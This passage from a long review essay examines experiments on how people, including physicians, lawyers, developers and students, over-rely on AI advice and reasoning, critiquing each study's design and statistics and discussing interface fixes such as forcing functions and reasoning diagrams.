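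An AI's reasoning can also include statements of confidence or doubt. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ending the reasoning with a sentence expressing confidence, one expressing doubt, or neither. They also varied whether the reasoning was correct. Each of the 68 participants saw all six combinations, with a different factual question each time.

| | Confident sentence | No sentence | Doubtful sentence |
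|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |
| Trust in the response (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |

The sentence was unrelated to whether the reasoning was correct, but people took it as useful information. They also responded to the reasoning itself, accepting 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning.

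The 86% should not be treated as overreliance, because a participant could notice the flawed reasoning and still be right to accept the answer. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI correctly answers that it isn't, but its reasoning places Miami in California. If the other questions worked the same way, people made better decisions with the confident sentence, because the doubtful one led them to reject more right answers. To find out whether confident wording increases overreliance, the researchers would also have needed to include wrong answers.

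Sun and colleagues also varied when people saw the reasoning. One group saw it with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third saw it only if they pressed a button. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, and the differences were not significant. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Participants said they used the reasoning to check the AI's logic and decide how far to trust it. They may have, but Fernandes and colleagues' results are a good reason not to take such reports at face value.

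### Which causes the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest where researchers assigned a feature at random and kept the rest of the display the same. In such experiments, making answers easier to check and offering higher rewards reduce overreliance, at least in maze tasks. Explanations raise ratings and overall agreement with an AI. Accurate sources lower agreement with wrong answers to hard factual questions. Summaries can raise trust without improving performance, and adding a sentence about certainty changes both trust and decisions.

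The evidence against long reasoning is weaker because Friedman and colleagues didn't assign length at random, and Fernandes and colleagues changed the model and the order along with the length. Kim and colleagues' finding about contradictions has a similar weakness, but Park and colleagues planted contradictions at random and found that people noticed most of them.

People may well take fluent text as a sign of truth, but this is still an inference because none of these experiments varied fluency alone. A researcher could test it directly by putting the same false step into a smooth argument and a clumsy one of equal length, then comparing how often people accept it. The researcher would also have to check that people understood both versions, since clumsy wording could hide the error or make people read more slowly.

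Explanations reduced overreliance in large mazes but not in Kim and colleagues' experiment, probably because people can easily see when a route crosses a wall but usually need a source to check a population figure. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much effort checking took, so this reason still needs to be tested separately.

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that effortful explanations would increase overreliance, and found that the harder written routes led to more overreliance than the drawn ones. Poor performance with long traces is therefore what their account would lead us to expect. Fernandes and colleagues present their results as evidence against that account because they take it to predict that effortful explanations reduce overreliance.

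Bhambri and colleagues found that raw traces took much more effort than summaries, while Fernandes and colleagues found no difference in workload. In the first study, people did little except read the text and rate it. In the second, everyone had difficult problems to solve, which may have hidden the extra effort of reading. People could also avoid that effort by asking for a shorter version or copying the answer.

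Park and colleagues found that confident wording made people flag fewer arguments but hardly changed their agreement or trust, whereas in Sun and colleagues' study a statement of confidence raised both acceptance and trust. Park and colleagues changed a few words within the argument and showed each person only one version. Sun and colleagues used a separate sentence and showed everyone all three versions, so people could notice that the AI sounded surer on some questions than others. Repeating Sun and colleagues' study with only one version per person would help show whether people respond to the confidence itself or to the contrast between versions.

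## Testing with professionals in medicine, law and other high-stakes work

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers, with little specialist knowledge and only a small bonus to lose. A doctor who reads the kidney argument knows some physiology, has treated similar patients and may be held responsible for the result. Doctors might therefore catch more errors, but they are harder to study.

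### What changes when participants are practitioners

Practitioners are scarce and busy, so their number usually limits what a trial can detect. The physician trial in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) planned for 35 participants per group to detect a 16-point difference in diagnostic performance, assuming a standard deviation of 24 points. The usual formula gives nearly the same number:

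n = 2 × 7.84 × 24² / 16² = 35.3.

Because the difference is squared, detecting one of 8 points would take about 141 physicians per group.

Volunteers may also be unrepresentative of their profession. That trial recruited through links on social media over five days, which probably attracted doctors already interested in AI. Researchers can ask about prior AI use and report it, but they still won't have the views of doctors who ignored the link.

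Most medical trials use vignettes, which are short written cases. A vignette gives every participant the same facts, but whoever writes it has already done some of the doctor's work by selecting them. In the kidney case, a doctor on the ward could go back and look at the patient's legs, but a doctor reading a vignette can get that information only if the researcher has prepared it for anyone who asks.

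The researcher also needs a correct answer that other specialists accept. Exam questions come with one. For open cases, specialists can agree on an answer before they see the AI's advice, and blinded graders can then score participants against it. Dropping every case the specialists disagree on makes scoring easier, but it removes the cases where doctors most want help.

Time pressure and responsibility are hard to reproduce in a trial. A trial can set a deadline, and could give half of the participants a shorter one to see whether they check less. But when the patients are fictional, a doctor can't harm them and won't have to explain the decision to a family or a court. Responsibility might make doctors check more carefully, but it might also make them reluctant to overrule a system their hospital has approved. None of the trials described here varied responsibility.

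Showing participants wrong advice also raises an ethical problem. Researchers can't reveal which advice is wrong before measuring whether participants notice, but participants who are never told may leave believing something false about medicine. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants beforehand that the AI can make mistakes, use only fictional or closed cases, and go through every planted error at the end. Researchers should also avoid sharing individual scores with employers, because a record of missed errors could harm a doctor's career.

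Planting dangerous advice in the care of real patients is unacceptable, so live trials need other evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the paper presents as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because if the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who copied its assessment and one who reached the same view alone could write much the same note. And since nobody knew which outputs were wrong, the comparison can't show whether physicians caught errors.

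### Wrong advice for physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of planted errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice too readily. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

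A copy of the trial's registry entry at Syfrah (2025) describes the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. Their choice of the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate answer and 9 if it was only reasonable. According to *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, the graders did not know which physician had written an answer or which advice that physician had received.

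| | Correct advice only | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the most likely diagnosis. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been even larger.

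However, the trial had no group without AI. A physician who ignored all three wrong recommendations might still have scored lower simply because they lacked the correct ones that the other group received. An earlier trial suggests that this can't explain much of the gap. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% and 74%, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, and the difference was not significant. But the physicians and the model were different, so a group without AI in Qazi and colleagues' trial would have been much better evidence.

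The registered outcomes cover only accuracy, so the trial can't show whether physicians found the flawed recommendations as useful as the correct ones, or whether those who liked the advice were the ones it misled. Physicians also didn't flag errors, so a low score could mean that they believed the wrong advice, or that they doubted it but still failed to find the right diagnosis.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that used the same kind of test to evaluate a warning. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, including three that were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating supplied by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher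 than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Physicians may have made this gain without examining the reasoning more closely, since they could take a red light as advice that the recommendation was wrong. The light would also fail when the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. To find out how much physicians relied on the light, researchers could show some of them green lights on wrong recommendations. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so researchers can't tell from it which of them helped.

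### Explanations that revealed the fault

Before language models became common in medicine, researchers tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

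Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 points above their unaided baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. With a biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not prevent the harm, even though they showed what was wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in a patient over 80, as the basis for a diagnosis.

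The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy rather than clinicians' opinion of the explanations. The explanations were images rather than arguments, and clinicians may not have known how to read them. A sentence such as "this patient has pneumonia because her bones are thin" might have been easier to reject. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that practitioners will notice a fault shown on the screen.

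Explanations that increase specialists' trust in an AI don't always make their diagnoses more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians trusted the AI and their own diagnoses more when they saw explanations, but their accuracy did not improve. In the later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. This average obscures individual differences, since 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

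### When citations seem to support a wrong answer

Physicians often say they want evidence before acting on an AI's advice. Those interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* were sceptical mainly because they couldn't see how a model had gathered the evidence for its conclusions. Citations seem an obvious remedy because a doctor can read the source and check whether it supports the answer.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 exam-style questions alone. After answering each question, the physician saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. The physician marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers kept the errors CORA made and added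 none.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The average hides how much depended on whether CORA was right, which the published counts make it possible to work out:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct before seeing CORA | 73.4% | 52.2% |
| Physician correct afterwards | 89.6% | 33.7% |

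When CORA was wrong, physicians changed about a third of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. No physician who started with a wrong answer in these cases ended with the right one. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so a physician who always copied its answer would have scored higher than the group's final average.

Physicians were still selective about the advice they accepted. They switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where they had started out wrong and CORA was right, and changed their answer in 35.4% of cases where they had started out right and CORA was wrong. Treating these changes as acceptances gives a d′ of about 0.74, compared with roughly 0.04 for the people who judged hotel reviews without highlighting in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. Part of this advantage comes from how the measure works with knowledgeable people, since a physician who starts with the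 right answer often knows why it is right and so has a reason to resist wrong advice.

The ratings of the citations went with a large difference in behaviour:

| | At least one citation rated as supporting | No citation rated as supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

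When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. In signal detection terms, they were more willing to accept CORA's answer when it seemed supported, whether it was right or wrong. But on questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% when they didn't.

According to the abstract, perceived support reduced resistance from 92% to 34.8%, but the researchers did not assign the support. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer could easily have read a vaguely relevant passage as proof. The comparison of resistance also rests on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose an experiment that varies the answer's correctness and the citation's quality separately.

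The study's design probably made physicians more careful than they would be at work. They had to judge every passage before continuing, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. In a clinic, a doctor may not open any of the citations. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the overall gain may have come from reconsidering.

Of the medical trials described so far, this one comes closest to comparing ratings with errors on the same items. But physicians judged only whether a passage supported an answer. A physician could find a passage useful because it showed CORA's mistake, as doctor B did with the kidney argument, and still mark it as not supporting the answer. The trial therefore doesn't show whether perceived usefulness or ease of use is associated with missed errors.

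The ethical problem arose at recruitment, when invitations described the study as an evaluation of an AI tool without disclosing that some of its answers were wrong. Physicians did not learn which ones during the session. Withholding this information was necessary to observe how they would ordinarily rely on the tool, but participants in such a study ought to get the correct answers afterwards, especially to questions on which the AI changed their minds.

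### Legal work and proposals

Trials of AI in law mostly test a different task, in which participants use AI to produce a document and graders judge its quality. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students completed realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders did not know who had used it. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, but made the students much faster.

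Choi and colleagues also surveyed the students, who reported more satisfaction when they worked with AI and correctly predicted which tasks it would help with most. Their ratings therefore agreed with their performance, at least when comparing tasks. This is plausible because a student can tell whether a draft contract saved an hour of typing, but the same student might not notice a clause that left the client liable.

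A newer trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared work done with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, with work done using Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources, and work done without AI. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that 127 students each completed six tasks, such as a client email, a contract and the analysis of a complaint, with two tasks under each condition. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. Work done with o1-preview also contained some invented material, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as much as work done without AI.

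Invented material in a finished document is a useful measure because it shows errors the author didn't catch, but it doesn't show how many inventions the students found and removed first. A trial could measure this by planting five false citations in an AI draft, asking lawyers to prepare it for a judge, and counting how many remain. The lawyers could rate the draft's usefulness before they learned the result. Both legal trials used students, and partners who regularly sign documents may check them differently or delegate the checking.

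Proposals for new products and services can't be checked for correctness the way legal citations can. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 global health submissions to a real competition. According to Harvard Business School, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were not. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others saw the recommendations with written reasons.

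Lane and Boussioux report that, across 3,002 decisions, the written reasons made evaluators rely more on the AI instead of strengthening their own judgment. They also warn that such reasons may lead evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. This would be a serious mistake for a competition and hard to discover, because nobody learns what a rejected idea would have become.

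The experiment measured reliance under real working conditions, which few other studies have done. But without correct answers to compare against, it can't show whether the added reliance was a mistake. A researcher could get clearer evidence by planting a factual mistake in some of the written reasons, such as a claim that a submission has no trial data when it does. If evaluators repeated the claim, the researcher would know they hadn't checked it.

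### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known case of practitioners misjudging AI's effect on their work comes from software development. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a trial titled *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

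The trial measured speed, so it can't show whether developers accepted faulty code or faulty reasoning. But it bears on usefulness ratings, because one of the six items on Davis's usefulness scale is about working faster. These developers would presumably have agreed that AI made them faster, and on average they would have been wrong, even though they had years of experience and had done similar tasks both with and without AI.

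The slowdown may no longer hold. In early 2026 METR reported a follow-up with newer tools, in which developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero change. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted to use it.

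Medical trials may soon have the same problem. Doctors who use a model every day may refuse to join a study that could take it away, leaving only those who value it least. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every doctor the model and comparing two ways of displaying its reasoning. But such a trial can't show whether doctors would do better without AI.

### Support while the decision is still open

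In most of these trials, the AI delivered a finished recommendation and the practitioner had to accept or reject it. Zhang and colleagues questioned this arrangement in a 2024 study of airline pilots, *Beyond Recommendations*. When a plane can't land at its destination, the crew has to choose another airport. A system can rank the alternatives once the problem arises, or it can keep the pilots informed about nearby airports throughout the flight, so that they already know their options.

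The researchers call the second arrangement continuous support, and they compared it with recommendations in realistic scenarios with 32 professional pilots. Pilots who receive a recommendation tend to start from it and work backwards to check it. Continuous support helped them reason forwards from the situation and consider matters outside the system's limits, though this forward reasoning could be disrupted. Pilots also decided faster when they had both kinds of support. The reported advantages concern how pilots thought and how quickly they decided, so a separate test would be needed to show whether they also got better at detecting wrong advice.

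In the kidney case, continuous support might mean showing the doctor changes in the patient's weight, fluid intake and urine output over two days. A steady rise in weight would suggest that the body was holding on to fluid. The doctor might then doubt step 3 before seeing any model's argument for it. But the display could also mislead, for example by leaving out the swollen legs, so a researcher would have to plant that kind of omission too.

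Giving advice earlier is not enough to prevent overreliance if the advice is still a diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which an AI suggested diagnoses while physicians were still gathering information, and reports a sign of overreliance. A physician who hears a suggestion early may stop asking the questions that would have ruled it out.

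Evidence is mixed on when professionals should consult an AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians consulted an AI either before or after forming their own view. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the average results don't show how physicians did when the AI's advice was wrong.

### What expertise protects against

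A study of skin diagnosis separately reported the cases in which the AI gave wrong advice, and its results seem reassuring for experts. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Lay people decided whether a mole was a melanoma. Physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a language model's explanation.

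Lay people were more strongly affected by the AI's advice, right or wrong, when it came with the language model's explanation. With the explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6 points. Physicians did not lose accuracy when the AI was wrong. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best with the prediction alone and gained least from the language model's explanations.

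The physicians' resilience is less impressive because they had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images, and wrong advice couldn't make an already wrong answer score any lower. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right on about 79% of the images, so they also rejected a lot of correct advice or listed it lower. Some of their apparent ability to recognise errors may have been general caution.

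The comparison with lay people is also indirect because the two groups did different tasks, as Xu and colleagues point out. In a better comparison, from Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, 320 medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did on the same task. So clinical experience probably helped. But physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, especially if it came with a language model's explanation.

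Xu and colleagues collected ratings of the explanations and of working with the AI. Their main analysis of lay people's accuracy used the ratings of working with the AI only as a control variable, so it doesn't test whether the people who rated the AI highly were the ones the AI misled.

Radiologists start from much higher accuracy, but wrong suggestions from an AI still reduced it, though less among the more experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

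| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These rows are nearly identical in the first column but far apart in the second, so an evaluation with only correct suggestions would have missed the main benefit of experience. Even so, the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy may reflect harder images or the loss of a helpful suggestion. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is also higher than most hospitals would tolerate.

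Expertise helps most when the reasoning contradicts something the practitioner knows and has in mind. A heart specialist who would reject step 3 of the kidney argument may lack the knowledge to spot an error about a rash, a bone scan or a search through cited guidelines. So if a study describes its participants only as "physicians", readers can't tell whether those participants knew enough to spot the errors.

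## Changing how reasoning is presented and testing the change

A hospital can't give every doctor a cardiologist's knowledge, but it can change what doctors see and do before they accept an AI's advice. Researchers have tried five main ways of helping people check reasoning:

| Approach | In the kidney case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The doctor chooses a treatment before seeing the AI's advice | Time on every case, including easy ones |
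| Diagram | The doctor clicks through the four steps and sees how they connect | Learning the layout |
| Flags | Software marks step 3 as doubtful | Checking steps that turn out to be fine |
| Editing | The doctor corrects step 3 and the model continues from there | Working out what to change |
| Feedback | The doctor writes an argument and the model comments on it | Writing the argument |

Another option is to show people arguments for and against an answer, as Palod and colleagues did, but this changes the text itself and not how people work through it.

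### Making people think before they accept the answer

Doctors had ways of interrupting hasty decisions long before they had AI, such as using a checklist, pausing before settling on a diagnosis, or making themselves rule out an alternative. Psychologists call these *cognitive forcing functions*. The idea is that people mostly decide by quick rules of thumb, such as "the AI is usually right", and that interrupting them as they decide makes them think more carefully.

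Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so guessing would get the ingredient right about 10% of the time and the whole decision right about 1% of the time.

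A simulated AI suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing the wrong one. Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with a list of the ingredients it had recognised and figures for how well each replacement would work. One version of this simple display also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared these displays with three forcing designs:

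- **On demand:** the suggestion appears only if the person clicks a button.
- **Update:** the person decides first, then sees the suggestion and can change the answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.

Each person answered 12 scored questions with one display and 12 with another.

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
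| AI wrong: picked the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI wrong: followed the whole suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

With the forcing designs, people accepted the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64% (p = .003). They accepted its whole suggestion 26% of the time instead of 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. The ingredient figure is the better measure of overreliance here because the AI's mistake was in choosing the ingredient. Someone who accepted that ingredient but chose a different replacement had still missed the error.

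The forcing designs did not undo all the harm. When the AI was wrong, people without AI picked the right ingredient nearly twice as often as people with a forcing design.

Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy, possibly because people did worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that on those questions, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with simple explanations and about 67% with forcing. If the AI had been wrong on only 5% of questions, the same rates would give overall scores of about 69% and 65%. The five-point difference when the AI was right may be chance, but forcing can make people reject good advice as well as bad, so researchers have to test it on both.

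### What the forcing designs cost in ratings

The average ratings only partly support Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On five-point scales, people found the forcing designs more complex than the simple displays (2.95 against 2.64), a statistically significant difference. They also trusted the AI slightly less with the forcing designs (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They rated the task as equally difficult with both. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in performance or ratings, so this experiment can't show whether the most effective one was the least popular.

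The rest of the evidence is correlational. People who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but this could happen even if the design had no effect, because someone who trusts an AI will tend to follow it. People who found the task harder did better at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The difference between forcing designs and simple explanations can't explain this, since people found the task equally difficult with both.

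A loss of acceptance is still quite plausible, and the experiment may have understated it. Participants took part for about 15 minutes and couldn't switch to another system. A junior doctor with forty patients would lose 20 minutes a night to a 30-second wait for each patient, and might look for a way to avoid it by the end of the week.

The researchers also checked who benefited by splitting participants at the middle score on a short questionnaire about *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

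| | High need: simple | High need: forcing | Low need: simple | Low need: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: whole decision right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would use it often (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

Forcing may have helped people who enjoy thinking more than it helped others, and could therefore widen the gap between them, as Buçinca and colleagues conclude, but the evidence is thin. The share who picked the right ingredient rose by 21 points in one group and 17 in the other. The gain in whole decisions was significant only for people who enjoy thinking, but the researchers tested each group separately, so this doesn't establish that the groups differ.

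Surprisingly, only people who enjoy thinking reported trusting and liking the AI less when the design used forcing. A hospital that introduced such a design might therefore annoy doctors who enjoy thinking, even though they gain at least as much from it as anyone else.

Deciding first also can't protect a doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI, and the AI's agreement may make the doctor more confident in that mistake.

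### Laying the steps out as a diagram

A better layout is supposed to make checking easier, unlike a forcing design, which adds an extra step. If people check only when it is worth the effort, a good layout could help them catch more errors without making them dislike it.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with school mathematics. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write solutions with and without planted errors, and presented them in four formats:

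- **Plain text:** the steps as ordinary paragraphs.
- **Interactive text:** the steps in separate blocks, which appear one at a time as the reader presses a button.
- **Interactive code:** each step as a line of simplified program code, with a panel that tracks the value of each quantity.
- **Interactive graph:** each quantity as a box, with lines for the calculations that connect them.

The three interactive formats also placed the problem beside the solution, listed its key numbers in a short summary, and gave each quantity its own colour.

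The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four who had worked unusually fast or slowly. Each of the remaining 125 used one format, assigned at random, to check ten solutions. They said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive code | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the solution correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
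| Identified the wrong step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. They did not differ significantly from one another in how well students judged the solutions. Students were slightly faster with the interactive formats, but individual times varied so much that the difference could be chance.

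Ratings broadly favoured the graph. Students who used it gave the highest scores for understanding the solution, finding errors and overall satisfaction. The code format scored highest for engagement, and the interactive text for wanting to study with it in future. Each student saw only one format, so the ratings don't come from direct comparisons. Students also found the most errors with the graph and took no extra time, so the trade-off between acceptance and detection that Buçinca and colleagues described is not inevitable.

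### When nine solutions in ten are wrong

The headline accuracy figures are weaker than they look, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, above the average for any format. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain they wanted to cover nine types of error without tiring the students.

The accuracy figures show that graph users flagged more of the flawed solutions than plain-text users did, however each group judged the one correct solution. To average 85.6%, graph users must have flagged 84% of the flawed solutions if they all accepted the correct one, or 95% if none did. The same calculation for plain text gives a range of 71% to 82%, which doesn't overlap with the range for graphs.

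They may have done so just by flagging more readily, however. In this invented example, both groups are equally good at telling right from wrong:

| | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 75% | 40% | 73.5% | 0.93 |
| Graph | 91.5% | 67% | 85.6% | 0.93 |

These rates reproduce the published accuracies exactly. To rule out such a case, a researcher needs a good estimate of how often each group flagged correct solutions. The paper charts this, but with only about 31 judgments for each format, so the 95% interval for each percentage can be about 35 points wide.

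The high error rate may also have made students keep looking until they found a mistake, so they probably caught more errors than people would with an AI that is rarely wrong.

These problems affect localisation much less, because a student who flags every solution still has to name the right step. Solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right about one time in five. Even if suspicion alone led graph users to flag ten more solutions in every hundred, guessing would add only about two correct steps, far less than the gap between 66.1% and 85.2%.

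Some of this gap might still come from readers miscounting the steps. If steps are easier to tell apart in a graph than in paragraphs, a plain-text reader could notice the mistake but type the wrong step number. Researchers could avoid this by letting people click on the faulty sentence.

### Checking the statistics

The paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = .004, for accuracy, localisation and time. At least two of these are probably copying mistakes, because three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places. The result is especially hard to believe for time, where the averages differ by less than seven seconds, individual times have a standard deviation of about 40 seconds, and no two formats differed significantly. The later conference version repeats the figure for all three outcomes.

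The U of 300.8 for the comparison of interactive text with plain text on localisation can't be right either. U counts how often a member of one group outscores a member of the other, with half a point for a tie, so it has to be a whole number or end in .5.

The graph's advantage over plain text in localisation is the paper's best-supported result. The paper reports a U of 153 for this comparison. With about 31 people in each group, chance alone would give a U of about 480, and 153 is more than four standard errors below that. Unless 153 is also a misprint, the advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance.

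It is less clear that the *graph* itself caused the improvement. The interactive formats all had a summary, colours, a side-by-side layout and buttons, which the plain text lacked. The summary alone could have helped a lot. If a shop sold 48 clips in a problem and a faulty step uses 84, a reader can find the error by checking the list of key numbers. In this study the researchers controlled where the errors went, but a model that misreads a patient's file might put the same wrong number in both the summary and the reasoning.

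The students could also have solved most of the problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues accept this and compare their participants to people who review someone else's code. The comparison is fair for an accountant checking a spreadsheet. It fits the kidney case less well, because a graph would show that step 3 rests on step 2 but not that the link between them is false. No format had a significant advantage for any single type of error. But each student saw only one example of each type, so this part of the study was too small to show whether a graph makes missing steps easier to notice.

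A better test would give half the participants plain text with the same summary, colours and layout, so that only the graph differed. It would also include as many correct solutions as flawed ones. Under the assumptions in the loan officers' example, each format would need about 550 judgments of correct solutions, or 55 people judging ten each, to detect a rise in false alarms from 20% to 30%.

### Diagrams of long traces

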